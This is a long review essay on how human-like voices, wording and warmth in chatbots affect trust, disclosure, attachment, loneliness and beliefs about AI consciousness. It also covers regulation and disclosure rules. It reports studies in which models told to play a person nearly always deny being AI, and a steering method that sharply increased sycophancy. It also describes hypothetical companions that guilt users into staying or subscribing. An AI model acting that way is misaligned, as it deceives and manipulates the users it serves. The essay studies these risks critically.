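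If people open up to machines because nobody seems to be judging them, human-like cues could make them less open. Some evidence supports this. Nass and Gorin's participants were more guarded when they spoke to a computer than when they typed, and Schreibelmayr and Mara cite work in which people who heard a voice in an online questionnaire gave the kind of socially desirable answers they would give a human interviewer. But Tourangeau and colleagues found almost no such effect in their much larger survey experiments.

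Gong and Nass's students, by contrast, wrote their longest answers to intimate questions when both the face and the voice were human. But longer answers are not necessarily more honest, since someone may write at length about a feeling of guilt and still understate how much they drink. To measure honesty, researchers need something to compare the answers with, such as a blood test for alcohol.

Until they have done that, a clinic could reasonably put its most sensitive factual questions in a plain written form and leave the sympathetic wording for later. Patients should also know who will read their answers. They may be right to feel that a machine won't judge them, but if a doctor reads the transcript the next morning, the machine-like appearance has misled them about their audience.

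### Children and learning

Hills and Henkel (2026) explain in *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?* that, under guidance from England's Department for Education, conversational AI tools for learning should not refer to themselves as "I". The department is concerned that children may form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

Hills and Henkel doubt that the word "I" makes much difference. They cite the 2026 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, in which a voice made a system seem more human but "I" did not, and another study in which an expressive voice left users no worse off than text. Hills and Henkel acknowledge that both studies tested adults.

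That is a serious limitation, because six-year-olds have had far less time than adults to learn that a program can say "I" without being a person. The word might affect children more than adults. But it might also affect them less than a name, a cartoon face or a message saying that the tutor missed them over the weekend, and the rule on "I" would still allow all of these.

The rule is easy to follow. A tutor can write "Check the second line" instead of "I think you should check the second line", and the shorter version is probably clearer. But a company might remove the word "I" and wrongly assume that this solves the problem.

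Henkel, who helped build Rori, a maths tutor that children use on WhatsApp, says the team instead concentrated on keeping the conversation about maths and passing worrying messages to an adult. These measures limit what the relationship can become, however human the tutor seems. They also deal with the risk that a child will tell the tutor something serious and nobody will act on it. Changing the tutor's wording would not remove that risk.

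Students may learn as well from a modern synthetic voice as from a human one, but the evidence on tutors' voices doesn't show whether a young child who hears such a voice every day will become attached to it.

Researchers could test the rule directly by randomly assigning children to one of two versions of the same tutor, one that says "I" and one that doesn't. They could measure what the children learn, whether they think the tutor has feelings, and whether they still ask a teacher for help. Detecting a small effect would take about 390 children per version, or more if whole classes used the same version, because classmates influence one another. Researchers could recruit that many through a popular tutoring app, with parents' consent.

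### The settings compared

| Setting | Stakes | Cue | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Injury | Name, gender and voice | Calmer drivers and less blame after a crash; no clear rise in reported trust | Limited: one simulator experiment by Waytz and colleagues, with no failure by the car |
| Driving with a talkative passenger | Injury | Voice that matches the driver's mood | Fewer than half as many accidents | Weak: 40 people in a game, and a borderline result from Jonsson and colleagues |
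| Complaints to a chatbot | Time and money | Face, name and "I" | Inflated expectations; lower ratings from angry customers | Moderate for expectations in Crolic and colleagues; weaker and disputed for anger |
| A robot's mistake in a restaurant | A meal or a discount | Human-like voice | Customers felt more supported, mainly when they got no compensation | Moderate for feelings: five experiments by Bruder and Paul |
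| Symptom checker | Health | Human-like voice | No clear effect on confidence, time or changes of diagnosis | Moderate for confidence, weak for diagnosis: 81 people in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues |
| Sensitive questions | Health and privacy | A robot in place of a person; voice in place of text | People felt less judged by a robot; a voice sometimes made them more guarded | Mixed, with little evidence on honesty |
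| Tutors for children | Learning and attachment | "I" | No effect on human-likeness in adults | Very weak for children, because the studies that Hills and Henkel cite tested adults |

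## Trials lasting weeks, surveys and usage records

Nearly all the experiments so far took less than an hour. A child who uses a talking tutor every school day may respond to it differently by the end of term. The child may tire of its jokes, or get into the habit of asking the tutor before trying a problem. Some users also become attached to a machine, which here means that they feel close to it and miss it when they can't use it. Outside the laboratory, people also decide for themselves how long to talk.

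### A month of ChatGPT, typed or spoken

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a version with a neutral voice, or speak to one with an engaging voice. The neutral version was more distant and professional than the standard ChatGPT voice, and the engaging one was livelier. They also randomly assigned each person personal topics (such as a treasured memory), practical ones (such as budgeting) or no set topic.

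The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use of the chatbot, and emotional dependence, which means relying on the chatbot for comfort or approval. The first version of the paper adjusted for usage time, in effect comparing people who had used ChatGPT for equally long. In that comparison, voice users were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. Dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging one. These differences are tiny. The scale averages nine questions, so answering just one of them a single step lower reduces a person's score by 0.11. Among people who used ChatGPT for a long time each day, those who used the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed.

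Holding time constant sounds like a fair way to compare the groups, but the participants chose how long to talk, and the voice may have affected that choice. Suppose that speaking has no effect on loneliness, but that everyone talks for five minutes longer when they can speak:

| | Typing | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Contented people | 5 minutes a day | 10 minutes a day |
| Lonely people | 10 minutes a day | 15 minutes a day |

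Random assignment makes the two groups equally lonely. But a researcher who looks only at people who chatted for 10 minutes will be comparing lonely people who typed with contented people who spoke, and will conclude that voices reduce loneliness.

Something like this may have happened in the trial. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that the most common condition among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT longest was the engaging voice with no set topic. The result for long daily use has the same weakness. Someone who keeps talking to a deliberately distant voice well beyond the required five minutes is probably unusual in ways the questionnaires did not record.

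A revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic. With about 327 people per group, the trial could usually have detected a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so a medium or large effect of voice over a month is unlikely. This agrees with the short experiments, in which adding a voice to text changed people's ratings only slightly.

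Fang and colleagues still found worse outcomes among people who chose to use ChatGPT more, and among those who trusted it more or felt more socially drawn to it. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising, so usage time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. The direction of cause is unclear in both results. For example, someone whose friends were away that month would have had more time for ChatGPT.

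The trial had two other problems. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished it, and if the text and voice versions led different kinds of people to drop out, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising less, and without that comparison there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

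Assigning a topic also changes what people get from a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) analyses a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations when people were assigned personal topics, but only about 10% when they could talk about anything. Support from an AI was better only when people had chosen it, although it changed their preferences either way. Trials that assign emotional conversations at random may therefore underestimate how much these conversations help people who want them.

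### People who choose to speak

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT when nobody gives them instructions. They had a language model search conversations for emotional signs, such as a user asking for support or the chatbot using a pet name, so no employee had to read them. In almost 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most of these signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often when people spoke as when they typed.

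That does not establish that a voice draws out emotion. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs, and ChatGPT's messages contained more of them in the text version than in either voice version. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

They are probably right, and the choice to type may matter too, since people who want help with a spreadsheet have good reason to type. However, nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and it could have a stronger effect on people who are used to talking to it.

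The emotional conversations came mostly from a small group. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months, each of whom had ranked among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. For most of the signs, the majority of these users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months, the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, though they became more frequent in some users. The records don't show whether the chatbot caused the increase or something had happened in those users' lives.

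A survey of 4,076 voice users found that a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to do so, and slightly more likely to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so people who used the new voice mode only on phones, where it was first available, would not have seen the questions.

Because of this concentration, the trial could miss an effect limited to a few users. If using a voice made one person in 50 more dependent by half a standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. A trial of 981 people could not detect that change, but the same rate among a hundred million users would make two million people more dependent.

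### Setting how friendly a chatbot is

The MIT trial compared only two personalities, both of which spoke. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested five levels of friendliness in text. They call a chatbot "relationship-seeking" when it jokes, expresses emotions, mentions experiences it cannot have had, confides in the user and shows interest in the relationship.

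To set the level, they changed numbers inside the language model Llama. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one friendly and personal, the other cool and functional. They then trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it at one of the layers made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made functional ones more likely. The amount could be anything:

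new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The researchers scaled the vector by a number, λ (lambda). At 1 they added the whole vector, at 0.5 they added half, and at 0 they added none, so the model behaved as usual. At −1 they subtracted it. They compared this method with written instructions, such as telling a model to be warm, and found that instructions were easier to undo. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point friendliness scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

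A separate test with 297 people confirmed that the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and stayed just as coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophantic behaviour rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but its more relationship-seeking versions were probably also more sycophantic, and the results can't separate the effects of the two traits.

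For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions, about 400 people per version, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal subjects, and half debated British policy. About 90% of those who signed up finished. In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

The following figures come from the four-week trial and compare the two friendlier versions with the two cooler ones on scales from 0 to 100.

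| What participants rated | Difference with the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting to consult it, or acting on what it said | +2.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

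People liked the friendlier versions more but did not find them more helpful. This fits the experiments in which warmer chatbots did not seem more competent, and the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues in which human-like cues did not raise trust. The small increase in reliance is a slight exception, but the subject of conversation affected reliance three times as much as friendliness did. Reliance was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed politics.

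### Liking fades, attachment doesn't

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the friendlier versions, and the rest from people finding the cooler ones more engaging over time. Novelty wearing off would explain the lower ratings for the friendlier versions but not the higher ratings for the cooler ones.

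This is a serious problem for research that relies on a single session. People found the friendlier versions more engaging, but the difference was almost three times as large after the first conversation as it was a month later. An experiment that stopped after the first conversation would have missed this decline. Companies commonly train models on people's preferences between individual replies or short conversations, so they may be selecting a manner that users will soon find less appealing.

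Participants' attachment, measured by their sadness at the end of each week's conversations, rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Their feeling that the chatbot understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists have studied in addiction.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew the conversations were about to stop. They were also about to lose a small income, since the researchers paid them £12 an hour. Losing that income could explain some of the sadness in every group, but not why people with friendlier versions were sadder.

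The trial also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. In a separate study with a single session, roughly 28% did, which is half the odds. Politeness alone would probably have produced similar figures in both studies, but Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random. On average across versions, people said goodbye to the friendlier chatbots about as often as to the cooler ones, so the behaviour fits an effect of repeated contact better than one of warmth. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

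Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed over the month. In 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. That figure means little by itself, because random changes in ratings would put about a quarter of people in this group. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a friendlier version instead of a cooler one, and one more for every 11 who had a friendlier version and also discussed emotional subjects.

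"Dependency" and "attachment" are strong words for answers on a rating scale. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people can form bonds that matter to them, but did not find that these bonds amounted to psychological attachment in the full sense or a behavioural addiction.

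Outside the trials, thousands of people mourned when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, largely because they missed its personality, according to Borges and Gill. Borges used the agent Liv for two months and wrote, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." Borges is not a typical user, having built and named the agent and modelled its humour on their own, but the remark suggests that knowing what a machine is may not prevent attachment to it.

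### The most appealing dose

Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness level of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, suggesting that people recoil when a machine overstates its feelings or claims life experiences it has not had. The trial tested only three levels from 0 upwards, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

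Kadambi and colleagues found something similar in a short experiment, where most of the benefit of warmth came from raising it from minimal to medium. Both results suggest that a designer can stop well short of maximum warmth without losing much of the benefit.

Liking and attachment peaked at the same level of relationship-seeking behaviour, so a company that adjusts its chatbot until people like it best will also arrive at the version they miss most, even if it doesn't intend to. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour on a 10-point scale, and scores rose by nearly 1 point a year. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, already close to the peak.

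### Wellbeing and beliefs after four weeks

The friendlier versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, and this benefit shrank over the month. They had no measurable effect on wellbeing. The difference between friendlier and cooler versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for loneliness and social connection (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges are narrow enough to rule out even a conventionally small effect, at least for an average adult who talks for 10 minutes a day.

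People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one session. Those who discussed emotional subjects had about the same emotional health as the one-session group, while those who discussed politics had improved. So talking about feelings may not have harmed anyone, but people who did so may have missed out on a more stimulating conversation.

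A month of use also changed what people believed about AI. Those who used a friendlier version rated AI systems 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on whether they really are conscious and can feel things like pain or pleasure. Most still thought AI is not conscious. A single session had no clear effect on the second rating.

Everyone in the trial answered the same questions, so the questionnaire can't account for this result, although Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspected that people call a chatbot conscious only because a questionnaire puts the idea to them. The tone of a chatbot's replies is poor evidence of whether it is conscious, and participants did not know that the researchers had set the tone. This result is the clearest sign so far that human-like wording can shift a belief, and a one-session experiment would probably have missed it.

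### Chatbots compared with people, puzzles and going without

Kirk and colleagues and the MIT team mostly compared different versions of a chatbot. Whether talking to a chatbot is better than doing something else is a separate question, and the answer seems to depend on how long researchers wait before measuring. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, describes short experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Results from longer trials have been less encouraging.

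Guingrich and Graziano tested the companion chatbot Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Users who most wanted company saw it as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported more effects on their interactions with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

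With about 90 people per group, this trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Still, the result for word games, which have no personality, gives some reason to question the idea that a human-like manner makes software compulsive.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. Nearly 300 first-term students spent two weeks texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a highly supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although its designers had made it as attentive as they could. One possible reason is that another first-year student could become a friend.

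Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, supply the comparison that the MIT trial lacked. They asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, chosen at random. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness. People who took it also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI.

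The result for loneliness is statistically modest (p = 0.03), and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to see friends. Getting things done was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, and during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If that explains the effect, making ChatGPT sound less human would not remove it, because a mechanical-sounding assistant could still fix someone's spreadsheet and so replace a conversation with a colleague.

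Sometimes an assistant brings people together instead. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a three-month study by Valerie Jones at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. The researchers gave an Amazon Echo to each of 34 people over 50 who lived alone, and asked them to use it for at least half an hour a day. Participants greeted it, played games with it and listened to its jokes. Loneliness fell a little, and it fell more among people whose Echo could make video calls. One man used his to call a niece he had not seen for a long time. His pleasure came from his niece, and a study this small can't show how much the talking device added.

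In the longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Moen, people who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier, and lonelier people later used chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained use of AI companions to lower wellbeing, through less contact with people.

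Repeated surveys are more informative than a single one because they show which change came first. They still can't rule out that a third factor caused both changes. Someone whose relationship is breaking down might turn to a chatbot in March and report being lonely in June, but would have been lonely by then anyway. The two-way pattern is still a reason not to treat the heavy users in OpenAI's records as proof of harm, since some of them were presumably lonely before they started.

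### Enjoyment and security

Surveys of people who already own voice assistants have a different strength, because respondents are judging a device they have lived with rather than one they first used that day. In KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas describes a 2026 survey of 277 users. Those who found their assistant more human-like, for example in its voice, enjoyed it more. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk once the researchers took enjoyment into account. The link between enjoyment and lower perceived risk was stronger at higher levels of comfort, so very contented users worried disproportionately little.

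Chen's explanation is that people judge the technology by how it makes them feel because they can't inspect it. That would be a worrying halo effect, because a pleasant voice doesn't affect who can obtain the recordings.

The survey can't establish this. Chen's team used structural equation modelling, which tests how well a diagram of causes fits the correlations between people's answers, but other diagrams may fit equally well. For example, people who don't worry about security may find it easier to enjoy having an assistant at home. The survey also covered only users, so it missed anyone who had got rid of an assistant over privacy fears. Lower perceived risk also doesn't mean that users were wrong, unless they underestimated the real risk or took fewer precautions.

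Cohn and colleagues' experiments give little support to Chen's theory, since a voice did not measurably raise ratings of overall trustworthiness. Researchers could test the theory by randomly assigning new owners assistants with plain or lively voices, then checking after three months how many in each group had muted the microphone or deleted their recordings.

### Differences between generations

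In a 2026 study, Cohn and colleagues compared four generations of American adults and found that older people, who grew up without talking machines, rated the system as more human-like than young people did. Members of Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, gave it the lowest ratings for human-likeness. They also rated it below average for trustworthiness and accuracy. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, rated it 1.6 points more human-like than Generation Z did on the 25-point scale, a difference three times as large as the effect of adding a voice.

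The voice raised ratings by about the same amount in every generation. Older people start with more trust, but there is no sign here that a synthetic voice is especially persuasive to them.

Cohn and colleagues also asked participants whether the system was like a real person, and why. About half of a sample of 400 explanations mentioned its conversational style. People who had heard the voice were more likely than those who only read the answers to mention whether the system seemed robotic. A voice can evidently make a system seem more human on average but also give listeners something to criticize.

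A survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of age from those of generation. Today's 22-year-olds may be sceptical because they grew up with this technology, in which case they will probably stay sceptical, or because they are young, in which case they may not. Earlier research doesn't settle this, since one study cited by Cohn and colleagues found that people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than middle-aged people did.

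In the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, a third of British adults had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of these users had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The odds of having used AI in these ways fell by about 2% with each year of age, so they were less than half as high for a 65-year-old as for a 25-year-old.

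Taken together, the two surveys suggest that young adults are both the least inclined to see a machine as human and the most likely to turn to one for company. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and the young people who turn to machines for company may not be the ones least inclined to see them as human. But the two findings are compatible, because someone can know they are talking to a machine, still want the conversation, and be sorry when it ends.

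## Arguments and laws about when machines may seem human

Labelling a chatbot as AI does not settle how human it should seem, because people can know it is a machine and still be sorry to lose it. Critics, designers and lawmakers disagree about how human chatbots should seem, partly because they worry about different things. Some want to stop machines from passing as people, while others object to machines that talk as if they care, even when everyone knows they are machines.

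### Machines that sound like machines

Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* insists that robots should look and sound like robots. It argues that letting AI appear human has no benefit, and predicts that companies will exploit the confusion to demand "AI rights". *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) focuses on voices, now that software can imitate regional accents and clone a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. *Human looking robots are a bad idea*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that marking a robot's neck isn't enough, even if the robot also answers honestly when asked what it is. It says the difference between robots and humans should be obvious at once, and predicts that this would prevent some scams "without any downsides".

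An obvious difference between machine and human voices would help people who can no longer tell cloned voices from human ones. In Gong and Nass's experiment, using a synthetic voice with an animated face did not reduce trust.

But mechanical voices are often harder to understand, and the one in the symptom-checker experiment did not noticeably make people more careful.

The rule might even help some criminals, who would ignore it. If every compliant machine sounded robotic, people would have more reason to assume that a human-sounding caller was human.

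Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, is more concerned about machines that seem conscious. *Is it time to write some enforceable Laws of Robotics?* summarises his 2025 essay, in which he argues that companies design chatbots to exploit weaknesses in human psychology and so lock themselves into people's lives. According to the summary, this argument suits Microsoft, whose Copilot has less personality than its rivals, but is not wrong for that reason.

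Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial gives Suleyman some support, because people who used a friendlier chatbot became slightly more inclined to think AI systems really are conscious. But chatbots seemed human to people mostly because the conversation flowed well, and a company can't remove that without making the chatbot worse. Companies could more easily follow a narrower rule that stops chatbots from claiming to share a user's feelings or describing experiences they cannot have had.

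Users can also tell chatbots to sound less human. *We need to stop pretending AI is intelligent*, an article in The Conversation, describes its author's practice of telling chatbots to call themselves "AI", speak in the third person, avoid emotional words and use a flat voice. People who enjoy a warmer manner can keep it. But those who make such changes will mostly be people who already feel uneasy, and someone who has grown attached to a companion chatbot has little reason to make it colder.

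### Fitting the cues to the machine

Xiao, Ng and colleagues propose a framework in which designers choose human-like cues to suit what a system can do, what it is for and who will use it, rather than follow one rule for all machines. The framework has four kinds of cue, each of which can be weak or strong.

| Kind of cue | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Two dots for eyes | A realistic face modelled on a known person |
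| Linguistic | "I", "maybe", "please" | Justifying actions and steering the conversation |
| Behavioural | Completing tasks online | Gesturing and moving objects |
| Cognitive | A brief expression of doubt | Appearing to monitor and correct its own thinking |

They treat the combined strength of the cues as a setting, α (alpha), that a designer can turn up or down to match the system's competence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a similar concern. He is quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* as saying that a robot's appearance makes a promise about its abilities. The face and name of the customer-service chatbot Jamie, for example, led people to expect more help than it could give.

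The framework is more useful than a ban for deciding whether a hospital robot needs a face, but α combines human-like cues that serve different purposes. These include faces, displays of emotion, and expressions of doubt such as "maybe". A designer who reduced all of them on an unreliable system would remove words that could prompt users to check its answers. It matters more whether a cue carries information, as in the submarine experiment by Carter and colleagues.

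Competence also varies by question. The kitchen speaker may be excellent on pancakes and poor on drug interactions, but it answers both in the same voice. To follow the framework strictly, it would have to detect the kind of question and sound less confident about drug interactions.

A more basic problem is that competence doesn't justify every human-like cue. If a chatbot has no feelings, "I missed you" is false however good the chatbot becomes at medicine or law. A rule that let machines seem more human as they became more capable would permit more and more such claims.

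Xiao and colleagues also want designers to match cues to purpose and culture. Matching cues to purpose doesn't settle whose purpose counts when a company wants long conversations and a customer wants a refund. The cultural differences found so far between countries are too uncertain to support a separate design for each country.

### Ease, access and comfort

Some writers defend human-like machines on ethical grounds. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed what researchers have written about the ethics of human-like chatbots based on language models in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*. They searched eight databases and collections of preprints and included 22 studies from 2021 to 2025. A scoping review surveys a field without grading the quality of each study.

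Most of the studies focused on risks, but Ferrario and colleagues also found arguments that a human-like manner can support people's independence, wellbeing and inclusion. A chatbot may be less intimidating than a formal interface, and other authors suggest that it can help people work out their identity or recover from trauma. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour taken together. The effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

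Much of the gain in access probably comes from letting people use ordinary language. Someone daunted by a benefits form may manage well by asking questions in their own words, and would lose nothing if the answers left out phrases like "I'm so glad you asked". The argument that human-like machines comfort people has a similar weakness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendlier chatbots briefly lifted people's mood but did not measurably improve their wellbeing.

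That isn't a reason to forbid them, because a short-lived pleasure is still worth something. People enjoy detective novels without expecting them to improve their wellbeing. The trial's averages are also a poor guide to the effects on people with few alternatives, such as someone who is housebound and awake at three in the morning. Comfort is a good reason to let adults choose a warm chatbot, but a weaker reason to make every assistant warm by default.

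### Four complaints

Ferrario and colleagues listed deception, overreliance and exploitative relationships among the main ethical worries. They found little experimental work linking such worries to particular designs or rules. This section considers four complaints separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The most straightforward case is a machine that deceives people into thinking it is human. A caller who thinks they are talking to a nurse may mention things they would never tell a machine. They have a grievance even if nothing bad happens, because they didn't get to choose whether to share those things with one.

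Simulated care can be objectionable even when users know they are talking to a machine. A chatbot's "I'm sorry to hear that" is false if taken literally, but so is a railway's printed apology for inconvenience, which few passengers take literally. The objection becomes serious when someone believes the chatbot's words, or turns down a friend's help because the chatbot already seems to care.

Loss of autonomy means that a cue changes what people do without engaging their judgement. Exploitation of attachment means that a company uses a bond for its own ends, for example by having a companion plead with a user not to cancel a subscription. Attachment alone is not exploitation, since people also get attached to old cars. But according to Ferrario and colleagues, companies have an incentive to exploit it, because they profit when people keep using a product, while users and institutions may bear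 the harm.

If deceiving people means causing them to believe something false, a human-like cue does not deceive someone who knows the facts but responds socially anyway. Similarly, a filmgoer can cry at a death scene without believing that the actor has died.

But people who know that the speaker is a machine can still be wrong about how often it is right.

A human-like cue can also work against people who believe nothing false. Suppose a woman types "goodbye" and her chatbot replies, "Already? I was enjoying this." She knows that it wasn't, but leaving now feels rude, so she stays for another ten minutes. She may reasonably object, even though nobody deceived her. One test is whether she would mind if the designer explained the line's purpose. If she would be annoyed, the line bypassed her judgement, but if she would laugh and carry on, the harm is hard to find. The test is less reliable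 for someone already very attached to the chatbot, who might approve of anything that prolongs the conversation.

### Disclosure and its limits

Disclosure is the standard remedy for misleading users into thinking a machine is human. Gausen and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare three ways to provide it. A company can put a label on the screen or play a recorded message. It can embed a hidden mark, such as an audio watermark, that software can detect. The third way is for the model's own replies to identify it as an AI.

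Labels are easy to add, but people stop noticing them, and a fraudster can leave them out. Gausen and colleagues show that Character.AI, a companion service, displays its notice in small type. Hidden watermarks have to survive compression and conversion to other formats, and detecting artificial speech during a live call is still difficult. Gausen and colleagues therefore want every model to identify itself as AI whenever a user asks directly.

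Their rule distinguishes what the machine is from the role it is playing. A chatbot playing someone's girlfriend may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" and may stay in character when asked "Do you feel lonely sometimes?", but it must tell the truth if asked "Are you a human?" The rule is sensible for fiction, but it doesn't help a user who is seriously wondering whether the machine has feelings.

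Gausen and colleagues tested what models do now by putting 20 versions of the identity question to six text models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Before each question they gave the model one of 35 system prompts, background instructions that a company writes and users normally don't see. They repeated each combination ten times, which produced 7,000 answers per model. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it said clearly that the speaker was artificial, so "I don't really 'identify' as anything" was a failure.

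| Background instruction | How often text models admitted to being AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Close to 100% for most models, much less for Hume's EVI |
| Play a named person | Below 50% for most models |
| Play the person and never break character | Lower still |
| Play the person and never say you are AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

Ten of the 35 prompts told the model never to say it was AI. Of the 2,000 answers each model gave to these prompts (10 × 20 × 10), fewer than 30 were honest. When the researchers also instructed GPT-4o and EVI to always disclose that they were AI when asked, the rate of honest answers to these prompts stayed below 25% and was often zero.

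Speech didn't change the results in any consistent way. Gausen and colleagues asked GPT-4o and EVI the questions in six synthetic voices, for a total of 42,000 tests. GPT-4o identified itself as AI more often in speech than in text, while for EVI the difference between speech and text depended on the instructions.

The role-play figures may overstate the problem. A user who sets up a game with "Jane" knows that Jane is a program, and may enjoy the game more if the program stays in character. But a company that presents Jane to strangers gives the model much the same instruction. The tests also used single questions in English, while a doubtful user might ask again. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Most of them already gave truthful answers as ordinary assistants, which suggests that developers could train them to do so in character.

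Even a perfectly honest model helps only the people who ask:

people who learn the truth = people deceived × share who ask × share of honest answers

A machine that honestly says what it is when asked helps only the people who ask. Suppose 1,000 people mistake a machine for a human and 200 of them ask whether it is a machine. If it always answered honestly instead of 1.5% of the time, the number who learn the truth would rise from 3 to 200, but the other 800 would still be deceived. Gausen and colleagues accept this limit, and give the example of criminals who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the voice is a machine's. Labels reach people who don't think to ask, so labels and honest answers work best together.

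Telling users that they are talking to a machine may do little to reduce their reliance or attachment. Students in Shechtman and Horowitz's study rated a partner presented as a program just as expert as one presented as a person. Kleinert and colleagues' experiment suggests that disclosure can make a first conversation feel less intimate, but participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew more attached over a month even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

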